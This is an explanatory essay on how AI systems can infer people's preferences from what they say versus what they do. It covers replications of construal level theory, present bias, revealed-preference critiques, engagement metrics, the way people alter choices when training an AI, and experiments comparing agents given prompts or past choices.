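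Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, then ran a far larger test, in which 78 laboratories collected data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Each person took part in one of four experiments, with over 2,900 people in each. All four used the same kind of choice between descriptions as the 1998 experiment. Two of them repeated earlier experiments, and the other two adapted the method to new kinds of distance. A positive d means that distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts:

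| Distance | What people imagined | Original d | New d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | Doing things in a new flat nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | Someone similar or dissimilar to them doing things | none | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who was 95% or 5% likely to get a job and move | none | 0.03 |

Only the result for time was both in the predicted direction and statistically distinguishable from zero. People who imagined next year chose 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19 on average, compared with 9.1 for those who imagined tomorrow.

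The negative result for social distance seems to come from a flaw in the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer than its concrete ones. For instance, "resisting temptation" can be described concretely as "saying no" or abstractly as "showing moral courage". People apparently prefer flattering descriptions of someone like themselves, so they chose more abstract descriptions for the similar person. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for how positive the descriptions sounded, the effect of social distance fell to 0.006.

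Sample size helps explain how the original experiment could have found an effect more than ten times as large. If its 32 participants were evenly split between the two groups, the smallest difference that would count as statistically significant was

$$2.04 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{16}} \approx 0.72$$

If the true effect is 0.08, an experiment of this size can reach significance only if its estimate is at least nine times the true effect. The typical experiment in this literature had 70 participants, which lowers the smallest significant estimate to about 0.48. When journals mainly publish significant results, a collection of such experiments will show a substantial effect even if the real one is tiny.

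Maximilian Maier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by reanalysing the data from Soderberg's meta-analysis. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated the effect of distance on abstract thinking to be close to zero. They also found far more positive results in the literature than such small studies should have produced. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack had used a different analysis of bias in his 2022 Replication Index blog post, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, to predict that the multi-laboratory project would find an effect below 0.2.

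Likelihood is probably the most important of the four distances for value learning, because a hypothetical question is about something that may never happen. Before the large project, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had twice tried to replicate earlier findings on likelihood, using larger samples (115 and 120 people, compared with 20 and 34 in the original experiments), and found no effect. There is little sign that an improbable purchase makes people think more abstractly, so the theory does little to explain hypothetical bias.

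### The defence of the theory

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply, criticises how the laboratories carried out the project. It lists inattentive participants, people who took part in a non-native language, translations that altered the meaning, and confusing or weak manipulations of distance. It also objects that the project never properly checked whether the experiments had made things feel distant. The reply's reanalysis of some of the project's data and its new experiment both show an effect of time on abstract thinking.

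Some of these criticisms are fair. For example, the people who were asked whether "next year" felt distant had been in one of the other three experiments. They rated next year as much further off than tomorrow, but they hadn't just spent several minutes imagining it. Inattention was also a problem, since 21% of the people in the time experiment couldn't correctly recall when the activities they imagined were supposed to happen.

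But inattention is unlikely to explain most of the difference. If a share $p$ of participants ignore the instructions, an effect of size $d$ among the others will appear as roughly $(1 - p)d$. An effect of 0.92 would shrink to 0.08 only if 91% of participants ignored them. When Calderon and colleagues excluded the people who failed the check, the estimate stayed at 0.08. They found no sign that the effects varied by country or language, so poor translation is an unlikely explanation too.

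The reply is more convincing on the narrower point that distance in time has some effect. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood preregistered their analysis and tested 485 students, who selected the correct date one day or one year ahead and then spent a minute imagining their lives at that point. Those who imagined next year chose 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, compared with 12.6 for those who imagined tomorrow (d = 0.28). But the paper also lists an unpublished experiment with 897 people in which distance in time made people think slightly less abstractly. In the multi-laboratory data, the effect of time rises to 0.12 for descriptions that sound equally positive.

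The effect of time may be between 0.1 and 0.3 when people make an effort to picture the future. Few people spend a minute picturing next year before they answer a questionnaire or type an instruction to an assistant, so the lower end is a better guess for most people.

Both sides' results depend on one questionnaire, which measures whether people describe actions by their purpose or by their method. The project didn't test other kinds of abstraction that Trope and Liberman include, such as thinking in broad categories. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary, also raises concerns about the design and measurement, but it mainly proposes that psychologists stop using such results to judge whether a whole theory succeeds or fails. An AI developer only needs to know whether to correct people's answers for distance, and these results give no reason to make more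 than a tiny correction.

### Does abstract thinking give values more weight?

Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance makes people think abstractly, and left out later effects on judgement and behaviour. It therefore remains possible that people rely more on their values for distant decisions. But it becomes hard to see how abstract thinking could be the reason. If distance raises abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of abstraction raises the weight people give to their values by half a standard deviation, then distance raises that weight by

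$$0.08 \times 0.5 = 0.04$$

standard deviations, which is too little to notice. Yet Soderberg's meta-analysis found medium-sized effects of distance on judgements and behaviour. Either those effects are also exaggerated or something else causes them.

Many of the reported effects of psychological distance may be exaggerated. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 published studies chosen at random, with 6,513 participants in total, and 19 failed to replicate. Because the studies were a random sample, this casts doubt on findings in this literature that nobody has repeated, including the difference between 0.25 and 0.40 that Eyal and colleagues found. Results on moral judgement are mixed. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when it is distant, and Gong and Medin found the opposite in 2012. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating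 Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* describes four larger experiments meant to settle the matter. Distance in time had no systematic effect, but people did judge wrongdoing more harshly when it was socially distant, as Eyal and her colleagues had reported.

A questionnaire can also make people think abstractly without mentioning anything distant, by asking about "honesty" or "security". In the multi-laboratory experiments, directly asking people to think in abstract or concrete terms had a large effect on their descriptions (d = 1.42). So the wording of a question could matter even though the distance of what it asks about hardly does. Any effect of wording would add to the mismatch between a broad question and a single act, which lowers the correlation between the answer and the act however people think.

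In 2009, Carlos Torelli and Andrew Kaikati found that people led to think abstractly gave answers more in line with their values than people led to think concretely, for instance about going out of their way to recycle a phone battery. Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, points out in *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals* that a third group, who weren't prompted to think either way, answered like the concrete thinkers. He concludes that concrete thinking is people's usual state. If so, someone answering an ordinary question about recycling may already be thinking much as they will when the battery runs out, and there is less of a gap for the theory to explain.

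Hanson also suggests that the "values" psychologists measure are ideals that people are proud to proclaim, and that abstract thinking is suited to talking and concrete thinking to acting. If so, abstraction would be hard to separate from social desirability bias, as it already is in the descriptions of everyday actions.

Experiments with real behaviour have given inconsistent results. Rixom and Mishra found that people who were thinking abstractly behaved more honestly, but lied more when lying would raise money for charity. In both situations, abstract thinking seemed to strengthen whichever value was relevant. In *Manipulating the odds*, Jaffé, Greifeneder and Reinhard (2019) tested whether it would also strengthen the influence of Machiavellianism, a trait that involves cynicism and a belief that the end justifies the means. Participants tossed a coin in private and reported the result,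 knowing that one side would earn a small bonus. If the pattern held, abstract thinking should have made the more Machiavellian participants more likely to claim the bonus. Jaffé and colleagues found this effect in the second of their four studies, but no consistent support for it across the series.

### Choosing for later and choosing for now

Even if distance has little effect on abstract thinking, people do choose differently for the future than for the present. In an experiment published in 1999 by Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman, people picked films to watch on three different days. Most chose something undemanding for the same evening, but 63% chose a serious film for the second day and 71% for the third. Some of them may just have wanted variety because they were picking three films at once.

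In 2009, Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman found similar behaviour outside the laboratory, using four months of records from an online DVD rental company. Customers took longer to return films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, than lighter ones, such as action films. They were also slightly more likely to return two films in the reverse of the order they had rented them if the serious one was rented first. Customers may also keep a documentary longer because they need a free evening to watch it. The difference in how long they kept the two kinds of film shrank as they gained experience with the service.

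Economists usually explain such results by present bias. In the simplest version, people count what they experience immediately in full, and multiply everything later by a number λ between 0 and 1. Suppose a documentary gives 4 units of enjoyment while it is on and 6 afterwards, from having learned something, and an action film gives 7 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the values for tonight are

$$\text{documentary: } 4 + 0.5 \times 6 = 7 \qquad \text{action film: } 7 + 0.5 \times 1 = 7.5$$

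so the action film wins. When the person chooses for next week, everything lies in the future, and λ applies to all of it:

$$\text{documentary: } 0.5 \times (4 + 6) = 5 \qquad \text{action film: } 0.5 \times (7 + 1) = 4$$

The person now chooses the documentary, though they expect the same enjoyment from each film as before. Read and van Leeuwen explained the snack orders in Amsterdam the same way.

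Present bias also affects choices in which no values are at stake. Maglio, Trope and Liberman (2012) give the example of someone who prefers $5 now to $10 tomorrow, but prefers $10 in 366 days to $5 in 365. The wait for the larger sum is one day in both cases. In the formula, λ reduces only the $10 in the first pair, so the person chooses the $5 if λ is less than 0.5. In the second pair, λ reduces both amounts equally, so the person chooses the $10.

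Construal level theory predicts that people rely on their values more when choosing for next year than for next week. This simple form of present bias predicts no difference, because both dates are in the future and λ applies equally to both. If there is a difference, this form of present bias can't be the reason, but people may just know more about next week. Someone who values benevolence but has an exam on Tuesday will say no to helping on Monday. Asked about a Monday next year, they have little to go on except how much they like helping.

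In the film studies, people's plans and their later choices were both behaviour. Renting a documentary costs money, so it reveals a preference just as watching an action film does. Without asking customers anything, a streaming service that recommends films from people's watchlists and one that recommends them from what they played last night could reach opposite conclusions about the same customer.

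### Which choice deserves trust?

In *Beware Far Values*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that people should distrust the emphasis they put on values when they think about distant things. People don't seem to neglect their basic values much in small, immediate choices, such as what to have for lunch or whether to hit the snooze button, so he assumes that they balance values and practicalities roughly right in these cases. They give values much more weight in distant choices. Either values matter more in those choices or people overrate them, and Hanson can find no good reason why values should matter more.

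He thinks the mistake is worst in politics and in forecasts of the distant future. These involve more practical details to get right than planning a party does, but people form opinions quickly because a policy sounds like something they value. When people's values differ, their errors may partly cancel out. When nearly everyone values the same thing, such as medicine, education or defence, he expects society to end up with far too much of it.

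A reader of the post objected that if people struck a good balance in immediate choices, there would be fewer addicts. On this view, distance helps because it removes temptation. A smoker deciding in January whether to smoke in June has no craving and can consider their health, their money and their children. When June comes, the craving may outweigh all of these without giving the smoker any new reason to smoke. Hanson's alarm clock example also counts against him, because some people put the clock across the room when they trust the decision they made the night before more than the one they will make half asleep.

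Hanson's argument also relied on construal level theory, which had much better support when he wrote than it does now. If distance hardly changes how abstractly people think, it's less clear that they overrate values whenever something is far away. But his point about policy doesn't depend on the theory. People may judge distant policies by their values because they know few details, and because a mistaken opinion has almost no consequences for them.

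The disagreement is about what changes as a choice gets closer. Sometimes a person learns something relevant. Ben may discover in June that no bus reaches the food bank before nine, which makes his refusal better informed than the promise he made in January. Sometimes he has learned nothing relevant since January, and the only change is that the bed is warm and the alarm is ringing. An assistant that sees only that Ben said yes in January and stayed in bed in June can't tell which happened, although it could check the bus timetable for evidence.

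## Is behaviour a more reliable guide than words?

Behaviour is a good guide to what people will do next, but a less reliable one to what they want. People act on mistaken beliefs, stay with options someone else chose for them, and keep scrolling after they have stopped enjoying it. They also choose differently when they know an AI system is learning from them. Even a complete record of someone's behaviour would not reveal their preferences unless the observer assumed something about how they make choices.

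### The case for behaviour

Behaviour can be a more reliable guide than words because choosing means giving something up. A traveller who books the more expensive hotel gives up money they could have spent on something else, so they have more reason to consider whether it's worth it than someone who is only describing their taste in hotels. The Cornell students bought far fewer daffodils than they had said they would, and a system that learned from their purchases would not have been misled by their predictions.

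Behavioural data is also plentiful. A music service can record dozens of choices a day from a listener who would never fill in a questionnaire. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that platforms rarely observe users' stated preferences, such as survey answers or clicks on a "Do not recommend" button. The platforms therefore rank posts mostly by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and viewing time.

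A few choices can be quite informative. Suppose an assistant believes Ana prefers either the station hotel or the hotel with the pool by one unit of reward, and considers both equally likely. Under the standard formula for noisy choice, with β = 1, she books the hotel she prefers 73% of the time. If she books the station hotel once, the assistant's probability that she prefers it rises from 50% to 73%. After three such bookings in a row, it reaches 95%.

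People also don't need to understand their preferences to act on them. Ellis and Huang's imaginary traveller didn't think to mention layovers, but a record of past trips would probably have shown that the traveller avoids long ones.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes three principles for safe AI. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and its "ultimate source of information" about them should be human behaviour. Russell thinks people have very little chance of writing down their objectives completely and correctly, so a capable machine that pursued a written objective could do great harm.

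He and his colleagues model this situation as an *assistance game*. A human knows what they want, and a robot has to help them get it without being told at the start what that is. The robot begins with a range of guesses and revises them as it sees what the human does. A robot that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to let itself be switched off, because a human who reaches for the switch probably knows something the robot doesn't.

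Telling a robot what you want is behaviour too, so Russell's principle counts words as evidence to interpret, along with everything else a person does. The principle doesn't require people to be good at getting what they want. Researchers have extended the game to humans who make mistakes or don't know their own preferences, but the robot then has to work out which actions were mistakes.

### What else goes into a choice

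According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, revealed preference theory considers only whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, regardless of the person's motives. The economist Amartya Sen objected to this in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". He complained that economists use a single preference ordering to describe a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces.

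An assistant that saw the polite dinner guest leave the last apple would conclude that she didn't want it. But *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's point that a choice "may reflect a compromise among a variety of considerations", of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one.

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from *normative preferences*, which represent a person's actual interests. They expect the two to differ most when people passively accept a default, when the options are complicated, when people have little experience, when a seller is trying to persuade them, and when costs and benefits come at different times, so that present bias affects the choice.

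Some evidence on defaults comes from four companies that changed how employees joined their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% belonged to the plan six months later. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% did. If the employees hired under the two rules were similar, at least half of the workforce at each company would have seemed to want the plan when enrolled automatically but not when they had to sign up.

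Another company gave new employees 30 days to say yes or no to the plan. Enrolment was between the levels expected under opt-in and automatic enrolment, and slightly closer to the latter. This suggests that many people who don't sign up when they have to take the initiative have not decided against the plan.

Choices also depend on beliefs. Some employees put all their retirement savings into their employer's shares. In surveys, employees on average rate those shares as less risky than a fund that spreads money over many companies. An adviser who concluded from these investments that the employees liked risk would recommend riskier ones to people who thought they were being careful.

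Experience can correct some mistakes. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people who have had a card for at least four years, and paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. New cardholders evidently didn't regard the late fee as a fair price for paying late. Beshears and colleagues therefore give more weight to what people do once they have had time to learn. This approach helps less with decisions such as retirement, which people rarely get to repeat, and it can't distinguish a settled preference from a habit. Someone who has taken the same train for ten years may never have noticed that there is now a better one.

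The options on offer also limit what a choice can reveal. A viewer who picks the least bad of three films shows only that they prefer it to the other two, not that they like it.

Beshears and colleagues object to ignoring people's own reports, though they don't think reports should replace behaviour as evidence. At one company, two thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. They might have answered that way to sound responsible, but that explanation fits smokers less well. About 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to. A system that counted only cigarettes would miss these failed attempts, which are also behaviour and support what the smokers said.

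### One slice of cake, three explanations

Suppose that a person at a party takes a slice of cake. An observer could explain this in at least three ways:

| Explanation | Reward for taking the cake | Reward for leaving it | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good chooser who wants cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| A perverse chooser who wants to avoid cake | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
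| A chooser with no goal | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake whatever the rewards are |

All three predict exactly what happened, but they call for different responses. A helpful host would offer the first person another slice and take the cake away from the second. What the host does makes no difference to the third person.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the same problem arises for a person's behaviour as a whole. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the method that turns rewards into actions, which includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly those actions, even if it is just one that ignores the rewards and does whatever the person does.

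Watching a person for longer doesn't show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. That observer can still build all three explanations, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, by reversing both the rewards and the planner, or by setting every reward to zero.

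The perverse chooser sounds absurd, and a scientist would normally reject such an explanation in favour of a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether preferring simpler explanations works, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. A believable explanation has to be long because it must specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, it must include how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

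The believable explanation cannot make up for this by summarising behaviour efficiently, even though a few goals can account for thousands of actions, because the explanation with no goal can use the same summary. Its program can use the believable explanation to work out what the person will do, and then label every action as serving no purpose. Suppose that the shortest description of everything the person would do takes a million bits. The explanation with no goal needs perhaps a hundred more. If the believable explanation needs another ten thousand bits to specify which actions are mistakes, it is the longer of the two.

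Simplicity can't rule out the opposite of the believable explanation either. Reversing that explanation takes only two minus signs, one on the rewards and one on the planner, so the two programs are almost equally long.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about the minus signs for any reasonable programming language. They argue less formally that believable explanations are longer than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that nobody has found a simple rule for telling mistakes from preferences, despite centuries of trying.

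Yet people interpret each other's behaviour all the time, and often agree on what it means. Nobody at the party would think the guest was choosing perversely. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that they don't get these assumptions from observation alone. An AI system would also need such assumptions to interpret people's behaviour.

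The usual assumption, expressed by a positive β, is that people choose what is better for them more often than not. This rules out the perverse chooser and the chooser with no goal, but a system that relies on it still mistakes a steady bias for a preference, as with the traveller who always booked whatever the assistant listed first. A longer record only makes the system more confident in this mistake.

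Other researchers model particular mistakes that people make. Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that infer a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Economists do something similar when they estimate how people behave and then decide which parts of the result to respect. For instance, they might respect a person's attitude to risk but not the extra weight the person gives to the present. Behavioural data can help measure a tendency like this, but can't show that it is a bias.

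The proof still applies if we ask the guest whether they like cake, because their answer is also behaviour. A guest who seeks out what they hate might praise the cake to get more of it. An AI system can learn from the answer only if it assumes that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is reasonable, but so is the assumption that people usually take what they want.

The proof matters most in practice when several explanations of the same behaviour are believable. Some smokers enjoy smoking and say they want to quit only because their family expects it, while others want to quit but can't. Both can buy the same number of packets, so purchases alone don't show which smokers want to quit.

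### When engagement measures impulse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, the host could refill it with less worry.

Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. *System 2* looks ahead and decides whether to open the platform. After each item, system 1 makes the user continue with probability $p$. Otherwise system 2 decides, and it leaves if it has had enough. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. Each item is worth $v$ to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. For every item, the user also gives up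 $W$, the value of what they could have been doing instead.

System 2 wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Once it has had enough, system 1 adds another $p/(1-p)$ on average. The expected net value of a visit is therefore

$$\frac{v - W}{1 - q} - W\,\frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The first term is what the user gains from the items they wanted, and the second is what they lose on the rest. Suppose that $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, and that a platform with $p = 1/2$ and $q = 4/5$ tries out two changes. One makes the items harder to resist ($p = 3/4$), and the other makes users want more of them ($q = 6/7$):

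| Version | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to resist | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| More worth seeing | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from six items to eight, but one lowers the value of a visit by 50% and the other raises it by 50%. A platform that measured only session length would judge them equally successful. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform cares only about its users' welfare, so the mistake is not caused by greed.

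If the platform keeps making its items harder to resist, $p$ will eventually pass 5/6. At 5/6, a session lasts ten items, five of them unwanted, and a visit is worth nothing. Engagement will rise steadily up to that point, but beyond it system 2 will stop opening the platform and the user will quit.

So whether people come back is better evidence than how long they stay, because people use system 2 to decide whether to return. But return visits are a crude measure. The user in the example returns to all three versions, which shows only that visiting each one is worth more to them than nothing.

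Kleinberg and colleagues claim only that session length can't show when something that appeals to impulse is bad for people, not that it always is. They also assume in their model that system 2's preferences are the real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can avoid assumptions of this kind, and whether an endorsed wish should outrank an impulse is partly a moral question.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

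Milli and colleagues compared engagement and stated wishes among users of Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. For each user they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all of these tweets in random order and said of each, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

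Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site than showing the newest tweets first did, so the algorithm was better if judged by behaviour. But users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the newest-first list, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in that list.

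The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Readers said these tweets made them feel angrier and think worse of their political opponents. They also reported feeling slightly happier, so the algorithm hadn't simply selected unpleasant tweets.

These differences are modest, and for tweets in general the algorithm did no worse than the alternative. The political result is still more informative than most comparisons of words with actions, because users were judging particular tweets they had just read. Many studies of values are weaker because they compare answers to broad questions with specific acts, a mismatch that was much smaller here.

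The researchers' next analysis makes it less likely that people said they didn't want angry political tweets because that sounds civilised. They picked the ten tweets each user had said they most wanted, out of roughly twenty. This selection was less angry and less hostile than the algorithm's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both selections, and users trying to look tolerant would presumably have rejected those too.

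Following people's stated wishes could therefore make their view of politics more one-sided. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately and not just on impulse. Following stated wishes may have the opposite effect with other kinds of groups. Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement on Facebook showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preferences showed them fewer.

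The selection was a limited test of ranking by stated preferences, because the algorithm had already chosen about half of the twenty tweets. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

### Choosing for the machine

Twitter's users knew they were answering a survey, but the algorithm had learned from what they did when they weren't thinking about training it. People who know a machine is learning from their choices may try to influence what it learns.

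Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have studied this with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and a second player accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

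Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, made 213 people 24 offers each, ranging from $1 to $6 out of $10. They told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI they would play against in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the others did (d ≈ 0.4). They may have been giving up money now to earn more later, since a fairer AI would offer them more.

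In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told some participants that only other people would meet the AI. These participants rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to meet it themselves. Both groups rejected unfair offers more often than people who weren't training an AI (d = 0.6 to 0.7).

Teaching fairness by rejecting unfair offers cost participants little. They received 5% of what they had won in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or a little over half a cent on average. People are generally more likely to accept unfair offers when more money is at stake, so participants might be less willing to teach fairness if it cost them more.

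Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments, with roughly 200 to 300 people in each, in which participants again gave up money to train the AI to make fair offers. The researchers then invited them back to play again, telling them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI kept up their changed behaviour, which the researchers think had become a habit. If so, collecting the data changed the behaviour the researchers were trying to measure, and even choices people make later, when no AI is learning from them, can't show how they would have behaved without the training.

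It is less clear that the participants were trying to teach fairness. According to TRIADS, the WashU institute that funded the work, the results were much the same when participants heard that nobody in the study would meet the AI, so a fair AI would benefit nobody in the study. Kool says in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the experiment may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. In the 2023 experiments, participants who were training the AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round, and the others didn't. The trainers may have behaved more fairly because they felt watched.

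A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), tested whether people were calculating what they could gain. Some participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals they would make themselves in a later session. A selfish trainer should accept every low offer, because doing so pays a little now and teaches the AI to accept the trainer's own low offers later. Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train AI. But someone who had thought carefully and wanted a fair AI would also have rejected those offers, so the result is better evidence against calculated self-interest than against careful thought.

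People can thus act to make an impression, just as they can give a flattering answer to a survey. Beshears and colleagues make the same point about ordinary choices, which people sometimes make to send a signal. Someone may play different music when their friends can see the playlist, and a system that learns from those choices will learn the tastes they want their friends to think they have.

Russell's assistance game allows for people who act in order to teach, and a robot that accounts for this can interpret their actions as teaching. But the participants in the 2023 experiments didn't know how the AI would learn. It might have been learning which offers people accept, or which offers are fair. If a person who would normally take $2 rejects it in front of the AI, the rejection is misleading about which offers they accept, though it may accurately show which offers they think are fair.

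## What happens when AI systems are told, and when they are shown?

An AI agent given people's past choices predicted their next choices slightly better than an agent given their written instructions. This is probably because people find it hard to put their preferences into words, even when they have nothing to hide. AI systems that interview people can help, but their designers have tested several of them only against more answers or users' approval. Systems that learn from choices can still misjudge why someone made a choice.

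### Thirteen choices or a prompt

Ellis and Huang's 267 participants had good reason to write careful instructions, because an AI agent would later choose between lotteries on their behalf and its choices could determine their bonus. Participants could look back at their own 13 choices while they wrote, and they had to stay on the page for at least a minute. They then made 13 new choices without knowing that the researchers would use these to grade the agents, so they had little reason to stick to what they had just written.

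The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Their success at predicting the new choices depended on what they had to go on:

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The prompt the person wrote | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

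Using the person's choices instead of their own prompt raised accuracy by three percentage points, or about 0.4 of a question out of 13. The difference looks less trivial next to the 65% that an agent could get right without knowing anything about the person. The prompt added six points to that baseline, and the choices added nine.

Two choices could do as well as a whole prompt, but only if they were informative. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, so most people chose alike and their answers revealed little about them. Two choices matched the prompt when they came from harder pairs, or from pairs designed to catch people departing from standard economic theory.

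People's prompts seem to have done worse because they left things out. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, and words like "highest" and "chance" appeared in them five times as often. Someone who writes "go for the highest chance of winning" hasn't said what to do when the likelier prize is much smaller, so the agent has to guess. Claude's prompts mentioned expected value more. They predicted people's choices about as well as the choices themselves did, which shows that a written description can contain the same information.

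It is less clear that the participants could have written such a description themselves, since Claude worked from their behaviour and may have described patterns they had never noticed. Models also differ in how well they write these prompts. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its predictions were 71% correct with its own prompts and 74% correct with Claude's.

Some preferences are harder to describe than others. Suppose someone takes $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40, but then takes a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. If $u$ is how much the person values a prize, and they weigh prizes by their probability as standard theory assumes, then

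$$u(30) > 0.8\,u(40) \quad \text{implies} \quad 0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(40)$$

and they should have preferred the $30 both times. Many people switch, and Ellis and Huang's questions gave each participant four opportunities to reverse their preferences in this or a similar way. Among people who never did so, the two agents were about equally accurate. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of the agent with the prompt by 4.1 points, but that of the agent with the choices by only 2.6. A person who puts extra weight on certainty would have to explain that to the agent, as well as how much they like money. Their choices already reflect both.

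Difficulty with wording is therefore a fourth source of the gap between words and actions, alongside the wish to look good, the mood of the moment and abstract thinking. The other three could have had little effect in this experiment. Few people would be embarrassed by their taste in lotteries, and participants wrote their prompts and made their choices in one sitting, about the same kind of concrete options. The earlier equation for stated preferences, $s = v + b_s + e_s$, doesn't describe this problem well because it assumes that the person has stated a weight $s$. If they never mention something, there is no $s$ for it, and the agent supplies its own weight.

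The experiment favoured learning from choices in one respect, because Ellis and Huang graded both agents on further choices. If someone habitually chooses the biggest prize and later regrets it, an agent that copies the habit gets full marks. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that the agents would be harder to judge where present bias or social desirability bias makes what people say differ from what they choose, since a person's true preferences may then be unclear.

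Results also varied widely between people. The choices worked better for 46% of participants, the prompt for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants had to pick one of the agents to make decisions for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better agent, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their inaccurate expectations. A setting that lets users choose whether an assistant learns from their instructions or their behaviour might therefore not help them much.

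Ellis and Huang also gave agents both the choices and the prompt. For about a quarter of the new questions, the two led to different predictions. In those cases, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Two assistants with identical information about a user could therefore act differently because their developers trained them differently.

### Some people give better instructions

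People may write poor prompts because their tastes are hard to describe or because they are bad at describing things. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, removed differences in taste by giving everyone the same goal. Each participant wrote instructions for AI agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. Without a deal, the seller could trade in the car for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000. A deal at $20,500 therefore gained the seller $2,500 and the buyer $1,500, while failing to agree gained them nothing. Participants earned a bonus that grew with their gains, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

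The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, while a numerical representation of what they wrote explained 63%. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues use the term *machine fluency* for the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's goals.

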